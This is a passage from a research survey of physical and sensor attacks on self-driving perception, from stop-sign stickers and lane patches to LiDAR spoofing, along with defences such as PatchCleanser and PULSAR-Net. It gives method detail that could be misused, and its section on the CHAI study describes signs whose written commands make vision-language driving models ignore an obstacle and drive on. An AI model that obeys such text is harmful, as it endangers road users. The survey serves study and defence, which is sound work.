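M is a mask that is zero outside the stickers, so the first term keeps the change small and confines it to the sign. NPS, the non-printability score, rises when δ contains colours a printer can't produce. In the last term, xᵢ is one of the photographs, and Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in it. J, the classifier's loss for the wrong label y′, is low when the attack succeeds.

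The attack aimed to make a classifier for 17 American road signs label a stop sign as a speed limit of 45. Black and white stickers did this from all 15 combinations of distance and angle in a stationary test, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video taken from a car approaching at up to 32 km/h. A poster covering the whole sign succeeded in every sampled frame. A second set of stickers, shaped like graffiti, worked from only two thirds of the stationary positions. Some of the successes were narrow, such as one at 1.5 metres and an angle of 45 degrees, where the classifier gave the speed limit a confidence of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

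The experiment did not test whether stickers could make a self-driving car ignore a stop sign, although these figures became famous as evidence that they could. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to two small classifiers they had trained, and they cut the sign out of each frame by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the pictures at random instead, the rate for the chosen label fell to 70%, although the classifier still misclassified the sign 90% of the time. A car has to find the sign first, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied that ordinary object detectors still recognised the stickered signs. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes each side's results in this dispute as valid for its own kind of model. Soon after the 2017 reply, Eykholt and colleagues extended their method to fool a detector.

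Later work has concentrated on making patches less noticeable. Road crews and other drivers can report an obvious patch, even if nobody in the car is watching the road. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on signs and reports that the most effective patches tend to be noticed because they cover the numbers or arrows, where drivers look. The paper's own patches stay at the edge of the sign and blend in with its colours, with a top reported success rate above 90% against sign classifiers.

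### Patterns on the road surface

Lane centring is a driver-assistance feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A network finds the lane lines in the camera picture, and control software steers along the path between them. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed road patches that look like dirty repairs and make the detected lane lines bend to one side. They attacked OpenPilot, an open-source system that people install in ordinary cars.

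A single bad frame has little effect here because the steering can only turn so fast. At 72 km/h, even a completely wrong steering command moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame. The errors have to accumulate over many frames, but each one also shifts the car and changes what the camera records next. Expectation over transformation treats the views as independent draws, so it does not account for this dependence. Sato and colleagues instead used a model of the car's motion to calculate where each wrong command would take it, computed the camera's next picture from that position, and optimised the patch over the whole sequence.

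They tested the patches on 40 recordings of real drives, once to the left and once to the right, and added the patch to the pictures digitally. The attack counted as a success if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time. It succeeded in at least 97.5% of the 80 cases and took 0.9 seconds on average. They compared it with two simpler attacks:

| Length of the altered road | Sequence-based patch | Patch made with single-frame expectation over transformation | Painted white line |
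|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

Painted lines are still a concern because they are easier to put in place than patches. For that reason, *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) considers vulnerability to such lines more serious than vulnerability to patches. It also cites tests in which false lines misled a commercially available car.

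An alert driver could take over before the patch has any effect. But when Sato and colleagues showed 100 people pictures of the view from the driver's seat, fewer than 25 said they would take over on seeing even the most conspicuous patch. People might react differently when driving.

The researchers printed a road and a patch at one twelfth of their real size and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. The software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed for. In 12 kinds of lighting, the angle stayed between 20 and 24 degrees to the left. For a test with a real car, they fed the false lane lines straight into the software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs, and its automatic emergency braking never came on. They did not drive a real car over a full-size patch, and they tested only OpenPilot, so other lane-centring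 systems may behave differently.

They also tried five defences, such as compression and blurring, that clean the picture before the network receives it. At settings that did not impair normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

### Camouflage against several cameras

A patch on a car disappears from view when the car turns, but camouflage covers the whole body, so some of the pattern is visible from every side. Earlier camouflage targeted detectors that find cars in a single picture. Many newer driving systems instead combine the pictures from all their cameras into one bird's-eye-view map of the surroundings. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a camouflage pattern against these systems in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*.

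The search adjusts the camouflage pattern so that, around the car's position, the network's internal map of the scene is as similar as possible to its map of the same scene without any car. The comparison has to focus on that area because the car takes up only about 3% of the map, and the rest obscures the useful signal. In simulation, the unattacked network found cars with an average precision of 0.618, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cars and false detections. Camouflage optimised over the full map left the score at 0.612, while camouflage optimised around the car reduced it to 0.191. Five older camouflage patterns, none of them redesigned for this network, lowered it only to between 0.559 and 0.593.

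Lyu and colleagues then covered a full-size Audi with the printed pattern and photographed it with six cameras, arranged as on a self-driving car. The network they had designed the pattern for missed 49.6% of the camouflaged cars that it had detected in ordinary paint. Three other networks, which they attacked without access to their internals, missed 51.2% on average, compared with about 36% for the best older pattern. One of the three is a smaller version of the original target, but the other two have a different design, so the pattern also works against designs it wasn't made for.

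Lyu and colleagues counted a detection in this test only if the predicted box overlapped the true one sufficiently, so a badly placed box also counted as a miss. A self-driving car would still have reason to brake for a car that it detected a metre or two from its true position. The results also come from separate sets of pictures, without a tracker that could keep track of a car through a few missed frames. Camouflage changes only what the cameras record, so a LiDAR would still measure the car's shape.

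Compression and light blurring did not help, and strong compression made the attack more effective. But adversarial training on 500 simulated scenes with the camouflage raised the original target's precision on camouflaged cars from 0.191 to 0.615. A smaller version improved only from 0.285 to 0.479, well below its 0.721 on ordinary paint. However, the training and test scenes showed the same camouflage, so an attacker who designs a new pattern against the retrained network might do considerably better.

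### Shadows and invisible light

An attacker can also change how an object looks without touching its surface. Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, added computed shadows and patches of light to pictures of road signs and reported high success rates. Networks with a spatial transformer, a component that repositions the picture before classification, were the most robust. The tests were entirely digital, so they don't show whether a real shadow would stay in the right place for long enough as the sun and the car move.

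Near-infrared light lies just beyond the red end of what people can see, but many camera sensors register it, often as a magenta glow. A driver may see a normal sign while the camera records a bright shape on it. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports an average attack success rate above 90% in almost all the camera positions tested. These positions imitated those of cars in different parts of the road.

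In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) tested infrared shapes that an attacker could switch on and off from a distance. They used two models to decide where on a stop sign the light should appear, then tested ten others on the same recordings of the sign. From 20 metres, eight of the ten misread every frame, although one of these also made mistakes at that distance with the light off. From 5 metres, seven of the ten read every frame correctly. Faster R-CNN, an object detector, failed in only one of eight combinations of distance and shape.

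Late recognition is not much comfort at speed. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 5 metres in under 0.4 seconds.

Kühr and colleagues drove past a speed limit sign in an indoor car park at up to 10 km/h. Seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of the frames, depending on the classifier and the run. The attack does not work in bright daylight. The researchers also didn't connect the classifiers to a car, which might combine many frames or check the speed limit against a map.

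A filter that blocks infrared light stopped the attack. Two classifiers misread every frame from a camera without the filter, and none from the same camera with it. This is the clearest success of any defence in this section, because the filter removes the attacker's signal before it reaches the network. But infrared light can help a camera at night, so a manufacturer may have left the filter out on purpose. Kühr and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for the attack's telltale colour around very bright areas. It found between 55% and 99% of the attacks, depending on the test, with two false alarms in about 27,000 ordinary images.

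Visible or infrared light aimed into the camera, instead of at an object, is a sensor attack.

### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software finds the same point in both and measures how far it has shifted sideways. Nearby points shift a lot and distant ones very little:

distance = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the two lenses and d is the shift in pixels. The software chooses the shift at which the two pictures match best. A repeating pattern creates a problem, because each stripe looks like the next one. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as

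C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s) for every whole number n

C measures how poor the match is at pixel x, and s is the width of one repetition. If a shift of d fits well, so do shifts of d + s and d − s.

Suppose a stereo camera has a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and a baseline B of 0.2 metres, and an obstacle is 20 metres away. The correct shift between the two images is 10 pixels. If the pattern on the obstacle repeats every 2 pixels, shifts of 8 and 12 pixels match about as well, and they give distances of 25 and 16.7 metres. The same 2-pixel error can therefore make the obstacle seem 5 metres too far away or 3.3 metres too close.

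Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that simple repeating patterns give an attacker fine control over this error. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Two classic matching programs and three neural networks had the same weakness, so it doesn't come from machine learning alone. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace it to the way stereo cameras sample and calibrate their pictures.

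*DepthVanish* had less success with simple repetition. In one test, a patch with a plain repeated pattern gave an estimated distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. Repetition makes a wrong match possible, but the software may still find the right one. The result seems to depend on the details of the pattern and the camera.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer than it was. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving program. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Making an obstacle appear farther away could be worse, since the car might brake too late, but the driving result involved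 a vehicle that appeared closer.

The same mistake can happen without an attacker, such as at a fence with evenly spaced bars, so manufacturers have a reason to fix it even if they consider attacks unlikely. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not work in their tests, and they propose a method that checks how similar the competing matches are and suppresses the doubtful distances.

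### Written commands for vision-language models

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and a written question as input and replies in text. In DriveLM, for example, such a model answers a series of questions about pictures from six cameras, and the answers determine what the car should do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked these systems with signs that carry a written instruction, an attack they call command hijacking.

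The attack needs no access to the model's internals, but it assumes the attacker knows the instructions the system gives the model. A second language model proposes short phrases, the attack tests them on several pictures of a scene, and the results guide the next proposals. A random search then chooses a phrase and its colours together.

On new street scenes, DriveLM with GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 81.9% of the time with a sign and 2.1% without one. With InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the rate was 51.3% with a sign, but the model gave the same unsafe answer 33.1% of the time without one, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

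Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and photographed them from a small robot car whose path another robot blocked. The right answer was to stop. The models told the car to drive on at these rates:

| Model | No sign | Sign on the other robot | Sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

Anyone can read the words used in this attack, whereas no passer-by could guess how the patterns in the stickers and camouflage above affect a network. The model recognizes the words correctly and then treats them as an order. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision and then gave the sign as a reason to go ahead. Better robustness to pixel changes would not prevent that. Whether such a sign counts as an adversarial example depends on what human judges are asked, because they agree with the model about what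 the sign says but not about whether the car should drive on.

Appearance still matters. In one example, a sign failed in one set of colours but succeeded in another with the same word. When a drone had to choose a safe roof to land on, wording from an older method with optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time against GPT-4o. Phrases from the new search in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and optimising both raised this to 72.8%. These results support Burbano and colleagues' conclusion that wording contributes more, but a model that simply followed written instructions would not be so sensitive to their colour.

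Instructions in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby may not understand a sign that the model follows.

Burbano and colleagues discuss several defences but tested none. The simplest would be to remove all text from the pictures, but this would also remove road signs and road workers' handheld signs. A better system would judge, as human drivers routinely do, whether an instruction makes sense in the situation and comes from someone entitled to give it. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder or easier to mislead in this way.

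### Certified defences against patches

The certificates in the first section limit how much every pixel may change, so they don't cover a sticker that turns red pixels white. A patch certificate makes a different promise. The attacker may change some pixels completely, but all of them have to lie within one area of limited size. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2021, provides such a guarantee for almost any image classifier by hiding parts of the picture:

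1. Cover part of the picture with a blank mask and classify the rest. Repeat this with the mask in a fixed set of positions, chosen so that at least one of them hides any possible patch completely.
2. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. If they disagree, take each minority answer and add a second mask, in every position in turn, to the masked picture that produced it. If all the new answers agree with the minority answer, return it.
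4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to any picture that the classifier gets right under every possible pair of masks before an attack. If someone adds a patch to such a picture, one mask hides the patch and leaves the same image as masking the original would, so at least one first-round answer is right. A wrong minority answer can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. A right minority answer always passes, because the first mask already hides the patch and the classifier is right under every second mask. The final answer is therefore correct whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

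On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly and certified 62.1% against any square patch covering 2% of the picture, or about 32 by 32 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224. It loses little accuracy on unaltered pictures. Its larger drawbacks are that more than a third of pictures get no certificate and that the classifier has to run dozens of times for each picture, which is a lot for a car that processes many frames a second. Larger patches require larger masks, which hide more of the object and leave fewer pictures with a certificate.

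Most of the attacks in this section don't fit the promise:

| Attack | Does a certificate for one small patch cover it? |
|---|---|
| One small sticker on a sign | Yes, as long as it stays below the stated share of the picture, which grows as the car approaches |
| Several separate stickers | No, unless the defence adds masks for several patches, which costs more time and accuracy |
| Poster over a whole sign | No, because a mask that hides the poster also hides the sign |
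| Road pattern | No, because it fills much of the picture and the network returns lane lines instead of a label |
| Vehicle camouflage | No, because a mask that hides the pattern also hides the car |
| Shadow or infrared light | Only if the whole effect, including any glare, fits under the mask |
| Repeating pattern for stereo | No, because the output is a distance calculated from two pictures |
| Written command | Not directly, because the proof concerns a fixed list of labels and not an answer in words |

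Another option is to change the signs. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) proposes new designs that are harder to turn into one another with a few stickers. Its tests used stickers covering about 5% of the picture, and the most effective attack placed several at once, which a one-patch certificate does not cover. The paper measures accuracy but does not prove a lower bound on it, so a better attack could reduce it. The stickers were digital. The paper argues that real ones would do less damage because of printing errors and camera noise, which is plausible if the attacker has not optimised the patterns for those conditions.

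## Attacks on the sensor rather than the scene

A sensor attack corrupts the sensor's measurements without changing the scene, unlike the stickers, road patterns and camouflage in the last section. Most research on these attacks concerns LiDAR, because self-driving cars rely on it for accurate distances and an attacker can send it false pulses from the roadside.

### How a false pulse becomes a false distance

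A LiDAR converts the time t that a pulse takes to return into a distance:

distance = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. In the first section's example, an echo after 200 nanoseconds came from an object 30 metres away. A pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds later gives 45 metres, so each extra 100 nanoseconds adds about 15 metres. If a false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds before the real echo, the object seems to be only 15 metres away.

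The receiver turns incoming light into an electrical signal, and the sensor looks for a peak in it, usually the strongest. A simple LiDAR can't distinguish its own pulses from another laser's. An attacker's beam reaches the receiver directly, while a real echo has lost most of its strength scattering off an object, so the sensor tends to pick the false pulse. The resulting point still lies in the direction the sensor was measuring at that moment, so an attacker can move points closer or farther away, but not sideways.

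An appearing attack, which LiDAR papers call injection, needs many false echoes that form a shape such as the back of a car. A hiding attack, or removal, replaces an object's real echoes with false ones. The object's points then appear at random distances, or so close to the sensor that the software discards them as unreliable.

Both kinds of attack can be synchronised or unsynchronised. In a synchronised attack, the attacker detects the LiDAR's pulses, predicts when the next ones will come and times the false echoes to match. The attacker can then control each point's distance, but only if the firing pattern is predictable. An unsynchronised attack sends pulses so frequently that some arrive during every measurement. The resulting distances are random, so the attack can't make a fake car appear, but it can destroy the shape of a real one.

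### From relayed pulses to false cars

In 2015, Petit and colleagues received a LiDAR's pulses and sent them back to it, which produced false points. A relayed pulse has to travel at least to the attacker and back, so these points always appeared farther away than the attacker. Two years later, Shin and colleagues used synchronisation to place points closer than the attacker, but only about ten of them.

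Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether false lidar points could make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, detect an obstacle about 5 metres ahead. They tried false walls and other shapes at various angles, but Apollo's detector did not register any of them as an obstacle. Their equipment could cover only 8 degrees of the horizontal view, which is too narrow to span a car at that distance.

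They then treated the false points as an adversarial example and searched for positions that would mislead the detector:

minimise L(x ⊕ t′; M) over all t′ that the equipment can produce

Here x is the detector's input from the real scan, t′ is the input from the false points, ⊕ merges the two and M is the detector. The loss L is low when the detector is confident that there is an obstacle. An ordinary gradient search succeeded only 30% of the time because it kept getting stuck. Starting it from many positions of the false points raised the success rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept another from leaving a traffic light. The method, Adv-LiDAR, required full knowledge of the detector.

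Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that none of 20 Adv-LiDAR attacks that fooled a newer version of Apollo worked on either of two other detectors. The researchers were also puzzled that 60 points had been enough for the attack to succeed, since a real car at that distance returns about 2,000.

Sun and colleagues attributed this to occlusion. Detectors learn to recognise a car that returns few points because it is mostly hidden behind another one. But these detectors did not take into account that a car directly ahead with nothing in front of it should return many points. Sun and colleagues copied the sparse patterns of partly hidden cars and placed them just ahead of the vehicle. The attack fooled all three detectors about 80% of the time and required no knowledge of their internals.

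The same physical rule provides a defence. If laser pulses pass straight through a supposed car and return from the road behind it, the car is probably fake. CARLO, a program that checks for this, reduced the attack's success rate to 5.5%. A detector redesigned to make more use of the view from the sensor's position reduced it to 2.3%. Both defences assume that an attacker can't produce enough points for a complete car.

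### Randomised timing and pulse fingerprints

Many newer LiDARs have two features that make false pulses less effective. Manufacturers added these features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, and the protection against attackers is a side effect.

Timing randomisation varies the interval between a lidar's pulses, so an attacker can't predict when the next one will fire. One sensor varies the interval by up to 300 nanoseconds, which can put a false point up to 45 metres from its intended position. Each false point gets a different error, so points meant to form the shape of a car end up scattered.

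Pulse fingerprinting gives each measurement a pattern that its echoes must match. For example, a sensor can send two pulses with a changing gap between them and accept only echoes with the same gap. An attacker who sends enough pulses will sometimes match the gap by chance. More pulses per measurement would make the pattern harder to guess, but eye safety limits the total laser power. Splitting that power equally among N pulses reduces the sensor's range to roughly 1/√N of its single-pulse value, so four pulses would halve the range.

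### Nine sensors, old and new

Until 2023, nearly all LiDAR attacks had targeted a single sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine LiDARs, three first-generation and six newer. They presented the results at NDSS, a computer security conference, in 2024.

Better equipment made the attack on the VLP-16 much stronger. It produced more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees, enough to draw a complete car. The attacker no longer has to exploit a weakness in the detector, and CARLO's assumption fails on this sensor. But of the seven sensors in the main measurements, the VLP-16 was the only one on which the attacker could draw a chosen shape. Earlier papers on appearing attacks had assumed that attackers could do this.

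| Sensor | Chosen false shape | Synchronised hiding | Unsynchronised hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16: fixed timing, one pulse at a time | Works | Works | Works |
| VLP-32c: fixed timing, two pulses at a time | Fails, because false points come in pairs at the same distance | Works | Works |
| Four newer sensors with timing randomisation | Fails | Fails | Works on three |
| XT32: pulse fingerprinting | Fails | Fails | Removes only about 100 points |

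The exception among the four sensors with timing randomisation uses a different wavelength from the attacker's laser, so its resistance says little about randomisation.

Unsynchronised hiding was thus the main attack that still worked on newer sensors. In an outdoor test with stationary vehicles, it made five real cars disappear from an Apollo detector's output for more than ten seconds. Sato and colleagues also fed the measured effects into a driving simulator. The simulated car never hit an obstacle when it used the fingerprinted XT32, but with each of the three other simulated sensors it crashed in all ten trials when the attack began at least 18 metres before the obstacle.

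Attacks that make false objects appear were much less reliable against the newer sensors. When the researchers added false cars to recorded scans using the VLP-16's fixed timing, five detectors accepted 80% to 100% of them. With the timing errors of the newer sensors, the detectors accepted 16% to 34% on average.

The detector's training data strongly affected the results. Even with randomised timing, one design accepted all the false cars after training on the nuScenes dataset, but only 16% after training on Waymo's data. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which made it easy to fool with a false car but hard to fool with a hiding attack. The Waymo version had the opposite problem. A developer who adjusts a detector to resist one attack may therefore make it more vulnerable to the other.

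According to their talk slides, Sato and colleagues informed seven LiDAR suppliers and three self-driving companies, and five of the ten were investigating the report.

### Tests on a moving car

The sensor study left open whether an attacker could keep a laser on a fast car. In earlier tests on moving targets, the targets travelled at no more than 5 km/h and were at most 15 metres away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that automatically finds and follows a LiDAR from about 110 metres away (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, NDSS 2025).

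The researchers tested the attack on a straight private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane for safety. The attack equipment stood at the roadside, 10 metres from the pedestrian. They made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and checked whether a detector found the pedestrian in the recorded scans.

At 60 km/h, the unsynchronised hiding attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. That is the braking distance at this speed, excluding the driver's or software's reaction time. The car takes three seconds to cover the 50 metres before that point, so the pedestrian was hidden for much longer than a few frames. Higher speed did not make the attack less effective.

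This first sensor had timing randomisation but no fingerprinting. For fingerprinted sensors, the researchers designed another hiding attack, which uses partial knowledge of the scan to send far more pulses at the moments that matter. This raises the chance of matching the fingerprint. In a stationary outdoor test on the XT32, which had resisted the earlier attack, it hid a car 12 metres away 98% of the time. The results on the road, with a different fingerprinted sensor, were less clear:

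| Distance to the pedestrian | No fingerprinting: hidden by the attack at 60 km/h | No fingerprinting: missed without an attack | Fingerprinting: hidden by the attack at 60 km/h | Fingerprinting: missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
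| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

Without fingerprinting or an attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres, so the attack caused the failures at those distances. On the fingerprinted sensor, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at 20 to 30 metres even without an attack, so the 50% success rate at that distance is not evidence that the attack had any effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at short range to scans in which their equipment failed to receive the LiDAR's pulses, and expect better equipment to fix it.

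They also tested an appearing attack at 60 km/h on an older sensor with fixed timing. The attack produced about 1,000 false points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the false wall. An appearing attack may need to work for only a few frames to cause hard braking, whereas a hiding attack has to keep working.

In these tests a person drove, so the attack could not affect the car's behaviour. For a closed-loop test, the researchers used a small self-driving vehicle with an older LiDAR and the open-source driving software Autoware.ai. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable model of an SUV. Under the hiding attack, it drove into the model at up to 5 km/h. In a separate trial at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there while the attack continued.

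Together, the two sets of tests make a strong case that the attack is physically possible, but no test combined high speed with automated driving. The aiming system can turn only sideways, so it assumes a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height. Autoware.ai is older software, and in this test it found obstacles by grouping nearby LiDAR points, a simpler method than the neural networks in current systems. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures. A camera or radar might still detect the hidden object.

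### Recovering the hidden echoes

This kind of hiding attack is fairly easy to notice because it fills part of the point cloud with random points. The car could then slow down, as a driver would in thick fog, but it still couldn't detect what was in front of it.

Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, developed PULSAR-Net, a method for recovering objects that jamming removes from a LiDAR point cloud. The real echo still reaches the receiver during an attack, but the sensor keeps only a stronger false pulse. PULSAR-Net instead uses the full waveform, the record of how much light arrived at each moment.

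It relies on the fact that many modern LiDARs measure in several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers record the same false pulses at the same times. The real echoes differ because each comes from a different part of the scene. The method has three steps:

1. A neural network compares the waveforms and labels each part as background, real echo or attack.
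2. The software removes the parts labelled as attack.
3. It finds the highest remaining peak in each waveform and calculates the distance from that.

Subtracting the average waveform works less well than PULSAR-Net because it weakens the real echoes and leaves some false ones behind. On simulated attacks, subtraction recovered at most 46% of the points to within half a metre, compared with 82% to 90% for PULSAR-Net.

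Yoshida and colleagues then tested the method with real laser attacks on a sensor they had developed with a major LiDAR supplier. The method recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% while driving at up to about 30 km/h. These are good results for a network trained only on simulated attacks. But the attacks were of a known type and weren't redesigned to defeat the method, and an attacker might try to make false pulses look more like real echoes. Most LiDARs on sale also don't give access to the waveform, so a software update alone couldn't add this defence to existing cars.

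### Moving the car on its own map

Driverless cars also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In scan matching, software compares the latest point cloud with a map or with earlier scans and looks for the position that makes them fit best:

minimise Σ e(T · pᵢ)² over all T

Here pᵢ is a point in the new scan, T is a shift and rotation, and e is the remaining distance to the matching point or surface. The surroundings determine how reliable the position estimate is. In a long tunnel, the walls fix the car's sideways position, but the scan fits almost equally well a few metres further forward. If only a few objects fix the position in such a direction, an attacker who hides them can cause a large error.

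*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a score for each place on a route. The score is high where the points that matter most lie close together, within reach of a single attacker. In one set of simulated hiding attacks, the average position error was about 0.3 metres or less at places with lower scores and 8.8 metres at those with the highest. Operators can also use the score to find weak stretches of their own routes.

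In a real test on a ground vehicle, the hiding attack caused errors of 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 metres in three positioning programs, and an appearing attack caused errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres. The earlier study of road patches calculated that a 0.29-metre deviation can bring a car to the lane line on a local road, so all of these errors are dangerous if the car steers by them. But the test assumed a vehicle that works out its position from LiDAR alone and follows a route the attacker knows. Nagata and colleagues suggested adding inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and don't depend on outside light.

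Adding inertial data does not always stop these attacks. The next attack by Nagata, Koide and colleagues, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), fooled three programs, two of which already combined LiDAR with inertial data. It uses a false wall that moves between scans, far enough to mislead the matching but not so far that the software rejects the points as errors. In simulations on a dataset with plenty of buildings and other features, the attack caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a wall that stayed still. It also worked almost every time in an indoor test with real equipment.

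The defence that Nagata and colleagues propose separately estimates the vehicle's movement from inertial sensors or wheel rotation and compares the direction and speed with those from the LiDAR. If they differ too much, the software ignores the LiDAR position and continues on the inertial estimate until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it caught 97% of the attacks. The inertial estimate becomes less accurate over time, so this fallback works better for short attacks than long ones. The best alarm settings are also hard to find for an unfamiliar route. Randomising the LiDAR's timing would probably stop the moving wall itself, since the attacker has to know the scan pattern to create it.

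### Radio interference

A LiDAR's wires and circuits can pick up radio waves. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used radio waves instead of a laser to attack five commercial LiDARs. Interference in the circuit that receives the echoes shifted measured distances by up to 10 centimetres, removed points or created false ones. On the VLP-16, they created more than 16,000 false points.

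Other effects came from the LiDAR's own safety checks, which monitor its temperature, power supply and motor, partly because a beam that stops moving could harm someone's eyes. False readings can make the sensor discard its measurements or shut down. After a shutdown, it needs a manual restart, even if the interference has stopped. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting don't help against false temperature readings because they only check the light.

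The hiding attack succeeded in 87.2% of frames when the attacker's car followed closely behind the target, and in 83.5% when the target turned past an attacker at the roadside. It requires much less precise aiming than a laser attack, but in these tests it worked only within about 4 metres. Jin and colleagues did not test a commercial self-driving car, whose other sensors and safety systems might limit the damage. They recommend better shielding, filters that block unwanted frequencies and circuits that cancel interference common to two wires. They also call for stricter standards, because the sensors they attacked had already passed manufacturers' interference tests.

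### Pulsed light, tape and heat

Similar attacks exist for cameras. A high-dynamic-range camera merges several exposures of different lengths to record both a dark tunnel and the bright road beyond it. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) concerns pulsed light aimed into such cameras. In principle, a short pulse can brighten one exposure and miss the next, so the two don't match. Software could compare the exposures before merging them and reject one that doesn't fit, but it would have to allow for objects that moved between exposures.

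*Perspective-Shift Attacks* (2026) deals with attacks that put tape over a car's sensors. The attacker needs physical access to the car but doesn't need a laser or have to aim anything. Where the views of two sensors overlap, the car could compare them before setting off and stay stopped if they don't match.

Researchers at NDSS in 2026 also presented an attack that uses heat against thermal cameras. These cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, which helps them detect pedestrians at night. Added heat can reduce the contrast between a person and the background or create a warm shape where nobody is standing. LiDAR doesn't measure warmth, so a car with both sensors can check whether a warm shape corresponds to a solid object.

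## Whether combining camera and LiDAR protects a car

Many of the attacks described so far corrupt one sensor and leave the others alone. Camouflage doesn't change the shape that a LiDAR measures, and false laser pulses that hide a pedestrian from the LiDAR needn't hide that pedestrian from the camera. Researchers therefore often treat sensor fusion as a general defence. The argument has three steps:

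1. An attacker can't corrupt every sensor at the same time.
2. At least one sensor therefore still measures the scene correctly.
3. The fusion software can tell which sensor that is and rely on it.

A sensor's data can be wrong even if no attacker touches it. A camera can miss a pedestrian at night, for example, and an attack on the LiDAR alone may then be enough to fool the combined system. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states the assumption behind fusion as a defense, which is that as long as one source is intact, some possible fusion algorithm could rely on it. The software in a particular car may not use such an algorithm.

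### Where the software combines the sensors

In early fusion, one network receives data from both sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, write its input as

F = [φ_img(I); φ_pc(T · PC)]

Here I is the camera picture, PC is the point cloud, and T is a calibration matrix, which converts a position measured by the LiDAR into a position in the picture. The two functions φ turn the inputs into features, which are lists of numbers that describe edges, surfaces and other details. The semicolon means that the two lists are joined. Most recent research models merge such features inside the network because doing so makes the models more accurate. On the nuScenes driving dataset, the BEVFusion-MIT model has an average precision of 0.664 with both sensors, 0.576 with LiDAR alone and 0.333 with cameras alone.

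In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the software combines the finished detections. It may treat a LiDAR box b_L and a camera box b_C as the same object if

IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ

Proj maps the LiDAR's 3D box to its outline in the camera image. IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and τ is a threshold.

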